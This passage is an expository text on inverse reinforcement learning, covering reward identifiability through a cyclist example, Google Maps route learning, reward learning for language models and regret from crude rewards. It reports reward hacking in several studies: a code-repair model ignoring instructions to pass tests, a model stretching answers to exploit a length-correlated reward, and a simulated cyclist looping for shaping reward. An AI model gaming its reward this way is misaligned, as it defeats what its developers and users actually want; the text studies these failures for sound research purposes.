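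The swing bridge breaks the first condition, and the second fails whenever someone cares about the action itself. A change in g can then cancel a change in h, so we can't separate the two using the data. Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues (2026) handled this in a study of people who read serialised fiction. Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero from then on, which fixes the remaining values. The assumption is reasonable for a serial, but many decisions have no comparable option to quit.

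### Learning values and reading off the reward

It is hard to get from a reward to the values of actions, because that means planning. Going the other way takes one subtraction:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(s′), where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

In 2021, Garg and colleagues used this in *inverse soft Q-learning*, which fits the values Q to the person's choices and then calculates the reward.

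Suppose B and the detour share a street that takes 4 minutes and has no busy junctions. The street ends at a fork, where the rest of B is worth −13 to the cyclist and the rest of the detour −15, so V at the fork is −12.87. If the method has learned that turning into the shared street is worth −14.87, the street's reward is −14.87 + 12.87 = −2, which is a penalty of 0.5 for each of the 4 minutes.

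Her choices determine only how much better one turn is than another at the same fork, though. Adding 10 to the value of both turns at the first fork predicts the same behaviour but gives the shared street a reward of +8. The method needs some other rule to choose between these answers. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote one version of it in a form that makes the rule visible. The program minimises, over the recorded steps,

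−ln π(a | s) + λ × (implied reward)²

up to a rescaling of the reward. The first term alone is behaviour cloning. The second prefers small rewards, much as Ng and Russell's penalty did, and setting λ to 0 turns the method back into plain copying.

Newer methods are meant to resolve questions this one leaves open. Rawat and Rust discuss two from 2025, one by Kang and colleagues and the other by Adusumilli and Eckardt. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a third. All three can work from recorded transitions, without a separate model of the transition probabilities.

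| Method | What it estimates | What the observer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | A neural reward | The reward of one action in every state |
| Adusumilli and Eckardt | Weights on features, allowing for errors in the estimated values | The features |
| Bajgar and colleagues | A probability distribution over rewards | A prior, and preferably some recordings from non-experts |

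Kang and colleagues prove that their method finds the best overall fit if the networks can represent the true values. Adusumilli and Eckardt's estimates are less precise than the classical ones when the observer knows the form of the transition probabilities, but more reliable when these are complicated. Bajgar and colleagues applied Bayesian inference to much larger problems, including two Atari games in which the program receives only the pixels. They recommend the extra recordings because the method learns how uncertain to be only in situations for which it has data. Nobody seems to have tested the three methods on the same problem, so the choice depends mostly on which inputs in the last column the observer can provide.

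### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Barnes and colleagues estimated rewards for a road network with 200 million states from 110 million trips, and kept another 10 million trips for testing. The states are road segments and the actions are turns. An average car trip took 13 minutes and covered about 100 segments.

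Learning a reward is useful for route planning because each destination creates a slightly different decision problem. A copied policy would have to include the right turn at every junction for every destination, whereas the same reward for each road segment can be used for all destinations. Google computes these rewards in advance, and an ordinary search algorithm uses them to find the best route when someone asks for directions.

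Several shortcuts made the training feasible. The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each. They merged segments that had only one way out and split junctions with many exits, which made training 2.7 times as fast in a test region with almost no effect on accuracy. They also simplified the model of the driver, which treats the driver as noisily rational for the next 10 segments and then assumes the driver takes the best route, which requires much less computation. This model was 70% faster to train than maximum entropy and slightly more accurate, perhaps because people plan the near part of a journey in more detail. Training the worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

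They measured quality by how often the recommended route matched the recorded trip exactly and by how much the two overlapped. They compared the results with those for the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| Measure | Hand-tuned penalties | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cars worldwide, exact match | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Cars worldwide, average overlap | 69.1% | 72.1% |
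| Scooters and motorcycles in nine cities, exact match | 44.8% | 55.6% |
| Scooters and motorcycles in nine cities, average overlap | 71.5% | 75.9% |

Barnes and colleagues report a relative increase of 16 to 24% in the share of trips that exactly match the recommended route. For cars, this is about 7 more trips in every 100, and half of all trips still differ from the recommendation somewhere. Measured by how much the recommended route overlaps with the one taken, the relative improvement for cars is only about 4%.

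Most of the gain came from a very flexible reward. In the nine test cities, the hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7% of car trips, and a learned reward based on general road features matched 45.5%. Adding a neural network and a separate adjustment for every road segment raised this to 50.3%. With the same flexible reward, maximum entropy matched 50.1%, and the 0.2-point difference could be due to chance. The separate adjustments account for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters, while the neural network has only 144,000.

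These adjustments often correct errors in the map data. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed and drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This fixed the recommendation, but the reward isn't good evidence that drivers like that segment. An adjustment for one segment also can't help with a new road, for which the model has only the general features.

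The match rate is therefore good evidence that the model predicts routes better, but much weaker evidence about what travellers want. Google recorded the trips while people were using its navigation, so the trips of drivers who followed its directions show what the app already recommended. Other drivers may not have known about a better road. The model used typical travel times, not live traffic, so a driver avoiding a traffic jam could look like someone who dislikes the street. All drivers in a region share one reward, so the model averages the preferences of people who hate motorways and people who love them. The match rate also counts a mismatch the same whether it delays the traveller by ten seconds or ten minutes.

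In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences. They mention improvements in live experiments with users but give no figures. Google could test whether the new routes suit people better by asking travellers to compare the old and new recommendations, or by counting how often they abandon each.

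### Learning from human-written text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Developers usually train a model on example answers by *supervised fine-tuning*, which makes each token of the example more probable. This is behaviour cloning, and it has the same weakness, because one bad token can lead to text unlike anything in the examples. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a proof that the possible loss from copying grows with the square of the task's length, so the loss could be up to a hundred times as large for an answer ten times as long.

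The best-known way to learn a reward for language models uses comparisons rather than demonstrations. People choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to give it the higher score. A comparison is informative even when both answers are bad, but somebody has to make it. Demonstrations already exist in large numbers, such as popular answers on question-and-answer websites, but they contain only answers that people chose to write. Bad examples have to come from elsewhere, usually from the language model's own output. The reward can then depend on anything that distinguishes the two sources, including length and punctuation.

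*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains models to reason from examples that contain only final answers. A critic compares an expert's answer with the model's and classifies one as the expert's or declares a tie. The model gets a reward when the critic is wrong or declares a tie. The table compares this method with training the model to copy the expert's answers and, where possible, with training against a program that checks the answers.

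| Task | Copying | Learned critic | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, correct | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems, correct | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, preferred to the expert's | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On the mathematics problems, copying the examples did no better than leaving the model unchanged, which gave 44.2%. The examples contained final answers without the reasoning behind them, whereas a model training against the critic could try out its own reasoning. GPT-5 judged the poems, so the results in the last row depend on how that model rates poetry.

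The critic was useful even without the expert's answer, which it had always seen during training. When a smaller model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem and the critic chose between them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. This suggests that the critic had learned more than how to check whether an answer agreed with the expert's.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that demonstrations taught style more easily than correctness. They trained a model to repair faulty programs using 22,000 human-written repairs. When rewarded only for passing tests, the model tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to. When rewarded only for resembling human repairs, it made small, human-looking changes but became no more accurate. Multiplying the two rewards raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the changes small.

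This seems to conflict with the results of Cai and colleagues, who improved correctness with a reward learned from demonstrations alone. The design of the critic may explain the difference. Cai and colleagues' critic reasoned before deciding and had an expert answer for comparison, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to about 36% when they removed either feature. Damani and colleagues' discriminator had neither feature, and a subtle bug is harder to see in a single program than a small edit is.

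In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested a reward simple enough to inspect, based on eight features of an answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the demonstrations for the main experiment. The table shows how often another model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

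| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Learned reward only | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Copying, then learned reward | 65.5% | 85.8% |

The learned reward helped most as a second stage, and it had to be refitted as the model changed. When the researchers fitted it once and then kept it fixed, the model over-optimised it. Because the reward rose with length, the second stage stretched the average answer from 574 tokens to 1,480, and the final score was 58.1% instead of 85.8%. Refitting the reward kept answers at about 650 tokens. Leaving length out of the features worked nearly as well, even with a fixed reward. A reward that needs constant refitting is useful for training, but a developer could not reuse it with another model as a description of good answers.

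### When copying is enough

Copying takes little computation and is stable, and it is often enough when there are plenty of demonstrations and the machine will meet similar situations. In the last experiment, copying 4,000 demonstrations did better than training on the learned reward alone. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that inverse reinforcement learning improved language models' performance only slightly over copying, though the answers were also more varied. A developer can therefore start with a copied policy and keep a learned reward only if it improves results on new cases.

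For some tasks the developer can avoid both. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, trained a model to estimate how much of a job a robot has finished, using recordings in which people had marked the stages and the mistakes. Developers can use this estimate to assess a robot that works quite differently from the demonstrator, but someone has to define progress first, which is easy for scanning medicine bottles and harder for giving someone a pleasant ride to work.

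Learning a reward is more worthwhile when the demonstrations leave out the steps that led to the result, or when conditions will change, as they did for the cyclist when the roadworks began.

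## Checking what the behaviour leaves undetermined

An estimation method usually returns one set of weights, even when many others fit the recorded rides equally well. Recording more rides of the same kind reduces random error, but it can't distinguish between weights that predict the same behaviour. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind could narrow the candidates to one reward function. If more than one would remain, the programmer needs to know how they differ and whether any of the differences would change the planner's advice.

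### Too little variation

Suppose the observer has only seen the cyclist choose between routes A and B, and she took B on 73% of mornings. B always takes 6 minutes longer than A and has 2 fewer junctions, so the records give only one equation, 2j − 6m = 1, where m is her cost per minute and j her cost per junction. All three pairs of weights in the table satisfy it.

| Cost per minute | Cost per junction | Minutes a junction is worth | Share of B, ordinary mornings | Share of B, 5 minutes of roadworks on B |
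|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 73% | 18% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 73% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 73% | 62% |

Observing a thousand more ordinary mornings would only confirm the 73%. A planner using the weights in the last row would keep her on B during the roadworks, with a regret of 1.5 per ride.

A second pair of routes helps only if it trades minutes for junctions at a different rate from the first. Routes that differ by 3 minutes and 1 junction give the first equation divided by two. The detour, which trades 10 minutes against 2 junctions, gives a new equation. Routes that trade 6.5 minutes against 2 junctions also give a new equation, but it is almost the same as the first. With 100 choices on each pair, the standard error of her cost per minute would then be about 0.6, which is more than the cost itself. With the detour, it was 0.08.

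### Scale against noise

Doubling both of the cyclist's weights and her noise leaves her choices unchanged, so her rides can't reveal the scale of her weights.

This does no harm if the planner only ranks routes for her, but it can matter when the planner adds her reward to something else. Suppose she rides with a friend who prefers A as strongly as she prefers B, but whose choices are half as noisy. A planner that assumes equal noise infers that his preference is twice as strong as hers and sends them both down A, although their preferences are equally strong. To correct this, the programmer needs evidence about how noisy each person's choices are, and some reason to think that their units of reward are comparable.

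### Potential shaping

Suppose the observer adds a third feature, the height gained on each street, with descents counted as negative. The office is 30 metres above the cyclist's home, so every route gains 30 metres in total. Any weight on height adds the same amount to every route, so the observer cannot infer that weight from her choices.

Height is an example of a *potential*, a function Φ that gives each state a number. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a trip through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted additions come to

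[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every term in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If Φ is zero at the end of the trip, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That is the same for every route from the same start, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Noisy choices don't change either, because the value of every action in state s falls by the same Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied these additions as a way to give a learning program hints. Other kinds of hints can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal but instead rode in a loop, repeatedly collecting the extra reward. With a potential and no discounting, the extra reward around a loop adds up to zero, because the program loses on the way out what it gained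 on the way in. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, potential shaping is the only kind of addition guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

The same theorem implies that someone inferring a reward cannot recover Φ from the behaviour. This ambiguity is usually harmless for a route planner, as long as the destination is fixed. If the planner also has to choose between a café on a hill and one by the river, the trips end at different heights, so the unknown weight on height can determine which café it sends her to.

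### What matters in a new environment

How much freedom is left? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this for a person who maximises reward plus λ times the randomness of her policy π. Choose any function v of the state. Then exactly one reward function produces her behaviour and makes v the value of each state:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

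A town with 50 forks and two exits at each has 100 unknown rewards. A person's behaviour gives one independent probability per fork, so it leaves 50 degrees of freedom in the rewards. These correspond to the choice of a value v at each fork, which is equivalent to choosing a potential for reward shaping.

But this reward is assigned to actions, so it includes an average over the possible next states, and that average depends on the old transition probabilities. Suppose a learned reward gives the cyclist −1 for riding towards the swing bridge and +10 for getting out of the queue there. When the bridge opens one morning in ten, the second term averages 10 × 0.1 = 1, which cancels the −1, and the learned reward predicts her choices perfectly.

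Then the bridge starts opening three mornings in ten. This lowers the true value of B to −16.5, below A's −16, so she should switch to A. Under the learned reward, the two extra terms now add up to −1 + 3 = 2, so B scores −14.5. The planner keeps her on B because the learned reward counts leaving a queue as a gain. If the learned reward had instead subtracted 10 each time she actually joined the queue, the extra terms would have cancelled however often the bridge opened.

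Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a more drastic result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Whatever expected rewards we choose for all the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives exactly those expected rewards in the new environment. This freedom disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, although the problem with the bridge remains. It also disappears if the observer allows only weights on minutes and junctions.

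In the old environment, these ambiguities don't affect the best policy. Perfectly optimal behaviour is consistent with more rewards than noisy behaviour is, since any reward with the same best actions fits it. But Skalse and colleagues point out that any such reward is enough for a machine to find the best policy in that environment.

| What the data leaves open | Same environment | New environment |
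|---|---|---|
| Weights, because every choice made the same trade | Harmless | Can change the best route |
| Scale against noise | Harmless | Harmless, unless the planner adds in another reward |
| A potential paid on actual moves | Harmless | Harmless if trips end in the same place |
| A potential averaged into the reward for actions | Harmless | Can change the best route if probabilities change |

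### Separating the reward from the planner

All of this assumes we know how the cyclist turns her reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a *planner*, their name for the planning algorithm. An observer who knows what the cyclist would do in every possible situation still has to work out which reward function and planner produced that policy.

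A policy can't be split uniquely into a reward and a planner, because any reward fits any policy under some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Here are four explanations for why a cyclist always takes B, each with the advice a machine would give if it tried to maximise the inferred reward.

| Planner | Reward | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the route with the highest total | −0.5 per minute, −2 per junction | Short, quiet routes |
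| Takes the route with the lowest total | +0.5 per minute, +2 per junction | Long, busy routes |
| Takes B whatever the reward | Zero | Any route |
| Takes the turn with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each turn she actually makes | Whatever she does already |

The second row reverses both signs in the first. Route A now scores 16 and route B 15, so a cyclist who picks the lowest total picks B. Someone who minimises −R behaves the same as someone who maximises R in every environment, so observing the cyclist after roadworks or a new bridge can't show which of the two they are doing.

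When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner of any explanation that fits on its reward gives the policy, so the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the one for the simplest explanation. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce either of the last two rows in the table, so those empty explanations are about as simple as any explanation that fits can be. Reversing the signs also takes very little code, so the second row is about as simple as the first.

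The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. In a rigged one, the true explanation could be a single character, but the language's designer would have had to know the answer already. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to state which of her actions are mistakes and how strong each bias is. They support this with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

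This tie matters because a machine that serves someone has to act for her as well as predict her, and the first two rows of the table imply opposite actions. A similar tie in physics wouldn't matter. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a hypothetical rival to general relativity that makes identical predictions, and notes that we could use either theory for predicting.

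### Replies to the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the result still holds if the measure of simplicity also counts how long a program takes to run. Some people have suggested to them that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. That would exclude the two empty explanations but not the reversed pair, which divides its complexity in the same way as the original.

Assuming noisily rational choice is more effective. The reversed explanation amounts to a negative β in that model, so requiring β to be positive rules it out. A zero reward would make her choose at random, which doesn't fit her behaviour. A reward for whatever she already does fits her behaviour on ordinary mornings, but it wrongly predicts that roadworks won't affect her. The assumption therefore helps rule out all three explanations, but it wasn't inferred from her rides, and it treats systematic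 mistakes as preferences or noise.

Suppose instead that the programmer pays her to arrive early, and she takes the fastest route. Her choice is evidence that she pursues what she wants, but only if we assume that she likes money, because a minimiser who hated money would also take the fastest route. Given that assumption, simplicity gives us some reason to think that she also maximises when she isn't paid. A cyclist who maximises when paid and minimises otherwise needs an extra rule for when to switch, though the rule could be short.

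Evidence about *how* a person decides might help more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These aims are opposites in this game but lead to the same action, though one calculation uses the cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell which calculation she was doing if they knew what its parts stood for. Variable names may help with this in a program, but the parts of a brain have no such labels.

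People often agree about what others want, which the theorem may seem to rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people agree, and conclude that they share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They suggest building such *normative assumptions* into the inference. This is difficult because, as their own evidence shows, judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

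So the theorem shows that objectives can't be inferred from behaviour without assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions have to be elaborate. For a route planner, it is safe to assume that the cyclist isn't trying to have the worst possible ride. Deciding which of her habits are mistakes requires assuming much more.

### Evidence that separates the candidates

Once the observer has settled on a model of how she chooses, a second environment can resolve most of the remaining ambiguity. On mornings when the bridge is three times as likely to open, she would take B 38% of the time under her true reward and 82% of the time under the alternative that rewards leaving the queue. A few weeks of rides would be enough to tell the two rewards apart. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or in most cases under two different discount factors, determines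 the reward up to a constant.

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless if she collects it forever, including after she arrives. But if the planner counts reward only until she reaches the office, adding 1 per minute turns her penalty of 0.5 per minute into a reward of 0.5, and the 30-minute detour goes from the worst of the three routes to the best. In practice, the two environments also have to differ enough, because nearly identical environments magnify small errors in the estimated choice probabilities, as the trade of 6.5 minutes did.

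A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. If the cyclist has a free hour, then with one minute left she chooses the next street for its own sake. With two minutes left, she also considers what comes after it. An observer can compare these choices to separate immediate rewards from later ones, if her reward stays the same over time and the observer knows the reward she gets at the end. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions, including that she could reach every state.

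An experimenter can also choose the tasks. In one design from *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a person can either stay in a state or move to a reference state worth zero, and the experimenter adds a known payment for staying. She stays if the state's value to her plus the payment is above zero, so her choice gives a bound on that value. Each task halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so ten tasks narrow a range of 2 to about 0.002.

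For the cyclist, we could start from a range of 3 to 10 minutes per junction and offer her pairs of routes that differ by one junction and by 6.5 minutes, then 4.75, then 3.875. If she always chose the better route, her answers would narrow the range to between 3.875 and 4.75. But with the usual noise in her choices, she would choose the better route only 78%, 59% and 52% of the time in the three choices. The closer the offers come to her true value, the less information each answer gives, so the observer has to repeat the offers or fit a model of the noise.

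For the common case where nobody can choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues have the machine propose a policy for each new task. The person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is worse than the best policy by more than a set tolerance. The machine plans with the weights at the centre of the region that is still possible, and each correction cuts the region through that centre, ruling out the weights on one side. With weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, they prove that the person makes at most 48 corrections for 2 features and about 6,300 for 24. If the task never changes, the machine may never learn the weights, but after one correction it can copy the demonstrated policy.

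Villin and colleagues' algorithm chooses environments for people whose choices are noisy. It tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. They tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new simulated environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. The version in the bottom row skips the first round of trying every environment and worked slightly better.

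| Environments used for the demonstrations | Ten that all differ strongly | Ten that differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| One, picked at random | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| All ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Chosen for information | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the environments differed strongly, nearly all of the improvement came from using several of them. Choosing them carefully mattered more when some were nearly identical. In another test, the algorithm often chose mazes whose goals were out of reach. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that the ordinary squares were all worth the same. A Sunday ride with no destination could similarly reveal which streets the cyclist likes. But the observer cannot learn any part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. The theory also assumes that the observer knows how noisy the person's behaviour is, though the guarantees weaken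 gradually if the estimate is off.

### Several people, and the whole set of answers

Observing more than one person can provide the variation missing from a single person's behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that several people share a reward and that the observer can put an upper limit on how much each loses by acting imperfectly. Each person's behaviour then rules out every reward under which their loss would exceed the limit. The remaining rewards form the *feasible reward set*.

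With the cost per minute fixed at 0.5, we assume that nobody loses more than 0.4 per ride on average. The cyclist takes B rather than A on 73% of mornings. If avoiding a junction were worth more than 4.5 minutes to her, her trips on A would push her average loss above 0.4, and if it were worth less than 2.5, her trips on B would. A colleague with the same preferences chooses between A and the detour, and takes A 73% of the time. By the same reasoning, his choices allow 3.5 to 5.5 minutes. Together, their choices narrow the range to 3.5 to 4.5 minutes, although neither of them always takes the better route.

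The result depends on the limit. The cyclist and her colleague actually lose 0.27 each. If the observer had declared a limit of 0.2, the cyclist's range would have been 2.7 to 3.7 minutes and her colleague's 4.3 to 5.3, so no value would have fitted both. An empty set is a warning that the limit is too strict or that the people want different things. With the cyclist alone, the observer would have got a range that excludes the true value of 4, without any warning.

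Kim and colleagues prove that adding a person never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and that the set shrinks if the new person shows enough new behaviour and has a strict enough limit. With enough coverage, the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if nobody is near-optimal. A constant reward always stays in the set.

Many methods instead return one reward from the set. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose one with a least-squares rule and note that this does not remove the ambiguity. The rule makes the estimate stable and repeatable, but a different rule would give a different reward that fits just as well. If the planner will work under new conditions, the programmer should therefore report the set, or at least its extremes.

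### A checking procedure

1. List the differences in features between the options in each recorded choice. If all the differences are multiples of one another, the data can't determine the weights. If they nearly are, the standard errors will be large.
2. Fix one weight and report the others relative to it. Note any later use that would add this reward to another person's or to a payment.
3. Look for features with the same total on every recorded route, such as net height gained, and mark their weights as unknown.
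4. Write down the assumed link between reward and choice, along with any support for it that doesn't come from the same choices.
5. Describe the conditions in which the planner will work. Among the rewards that fit nearly as well as the best one, search for those that favour each possible route. If the same route wins under all of them, the ambiguity is harmless for that decision.
6. If different routes win, find conditions under which the surviving rewards predict clearly different behaviour, observe the person there, and start again.

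In step 5, the three pairs of weights from the start give different predictions as soon as roadworks add 5 minutes to B. The roadworks also make a good experiment, because over ten such mornings the three pairs predict about 2, 0 and 6 trips on B. If the cyclist takes B twice, that result is more than 20 times as probable under the weights (0.5, 2) as under either of the other pairs.

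## Measuring the loss from a crude reward function

A planner's reward function is usually crude because it leaves out, coarsens or wrongly weights things the cyclist cares about. The programmer may have had to pick one of several reward functions that fit the cyclist's rides, or may never have recorded the junctions. In either case, the cyclist cares about how much worse her rides become, which is the planner's regret under her true reward.

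### How the choice of routes changes the loss

Suppose the planner counts only minutes, at −0.5 each, and a new main road offers a 14-minute ride across 9 busy junctions.

| Route | Minutes | Busy junctions | Crude reward | True reward | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | −10 | −16 | 6 |
| B | 26 | 1 | −13 | −15 | 2 |
| Main road | 14 | 9 | −7 | −25 | 18 |

Before the main road opens, the planner picks A, with a regret of 1, equivalent to 2 minutes. Once the road opens, the planner sends her along it, and the regret rises to 10, equivalent to 20 minutes. The crude reward has not changed, but adding a route has increased the loss. If the planner had used her true reward, an extra route could not have made her worse off.

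The last column, which is the crude reward minus the true one, explains the difference. Rearranging the definition of regret gives

regret = (overestimate of the chosen route − overestimate of the best route) − (crude score of the chosen route − crude score of the best route)

For the main road, this is (18 − 2) − 6 = 10. The planner picks the route with the highest crude score, so the second bracket is never negative, and regret can't exceed the difference in overestimates. If every route crossed 3 junctions, the planner would overestimate all the routes by the same amount, and ignoring junctions would cause no regret. Regret can arise when the crude reward overestimates some routes more than others, which is more likely with a longer list of routes.

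### A bound for small errors everywhere

If the crude reward is nearly right everywhere, the loss is limited. Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the crude one, and suppose they differ by at most ε for every state and action. Over time, the difference in any policy's value is then at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Let π* be the best policy under r and π̂ the best under r̂. Switching from r to r̂ lowers the value of π* by at most ε/(1 − γ). Under r̂, π̂ does at least as well as π*. Switching back to r lowers the value of π̂ by at most ε/(1 − γ) again. Therefore

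regret ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum discounted return is 100, so the regret is at most a fifth of the maximum. This upper bound is always a fraction 2ε of the maximum, however far ahead the person plans.

The bound can't be improved without more information. Suppose one policy truly earns 0.6 at every step and another earns 0.4, while the crude reward gives both 0.5. The crude reward is never wrong by more than 0.1, but a planner that breaks the tie by choosing the second policy loses 0.2 per step, or 20 in total.

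The guarantee is weaker for small errors in learned *values*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a 1994 result by Singh and Yee for a machine that picks the best action according to estimated state values. If those estimates are off by at most ε, the regret is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). On the same scale of 0 to 100, the bound for an error of 1 is 198, which exceeds the largest possible regret of 100.

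### Accuracy on the recorded rides

The bound requires the reward to be accurate everywhere, but a programmer can usually check it only on recorded behaviour. Suppose that on every recorded ride, the cyclist crossed one busy junction for every 5 minutes of riding. That is a fifth of a junction per minute, which lowers her true score by 0.4, so a crude reward of −0.9 per minute gives the exact true score for every recorded ride. It scores the main road at −12.6 and route B at −23.4, so the planner picks the main road and the regret is still 10, even though the reward has zero error on the recorded rides.

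A low average error doesn't help much either. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an average error of 0.01 over the records could come entirely from one place that makes up 1% of them, where the crude reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. A machine optimising the crude reward will stay there indefinitely if it can, and with γ = 0.99 the loss can be almost 100, the maximum possible. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the general reason, which is that a test set shows that a reward is accurate for the situations in that set, but optimising the reward changes which situations occur.

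Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this. In a simulated maze, Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. An expert heading for the goal almost never goes near that spot, so the two rewards are practically identical on the expert's data. A program trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

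### What happens to things the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a reward that omits some of the things a person cares about. They model the world as a list of attributes, and the person is always better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The machine's reward rises with some attributes and does not depend on the rest, and the machine keeps increasing its reward for as long as it can.

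If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little more, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward counts, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled. The reward doesn't have to penalize an omitted attribute for this to happen.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement, and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, and it can reach 20 when all four amounts are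 5. If the site keeps shifting resources until diversity and well-being are zero, revenue and engagement are 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

The harm in this version is limited because the amounts can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm can grow without limit if two other conditions also hold. An omitted attribute can fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or bad for the person.

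Suppose a controller divides 10 litres of water a day between a garden and its owner's drinking supply. The owner's utility is ln(garden) + ln(drinking), but the controller's reward counts only the garden's water. An equal split gives the owner a utility of 3.2. If a valve always reserves 1 litre for drinking, the controller sends the other 9 to the garden, and the owner's utility is 2.2. If the valve reserves only 0.01 litres, utility drops to −2.3, and it falls without limit as the reserve approaches zero.

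If utility were the total amount of water, moving a litre from one use to the other would never matter, and the controller could do no harm. The second condition would then fail, because an extreme division would be neither impossible nor bad. In the cyclist's case, the harm stays bounded simply because no route has more than 9 busy junctions.

The theorem also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the ones the reward includes, which is often but not always true. If the quiet streets in her town were also the fastest, a planner that minimised only travel time would keep her away from junctions even though its reward omits them.

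Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss disappears if the machine has to leave the attributes omitted from its reward unchanged, because every gain in its score is then a real gain. This requires knowing which attributes to protect. They also show that a person can keep gaining by updating the reward often enough, provided the machine moves slowly and doesn't waste resources.

### What stronger optimisation does to a crude reward

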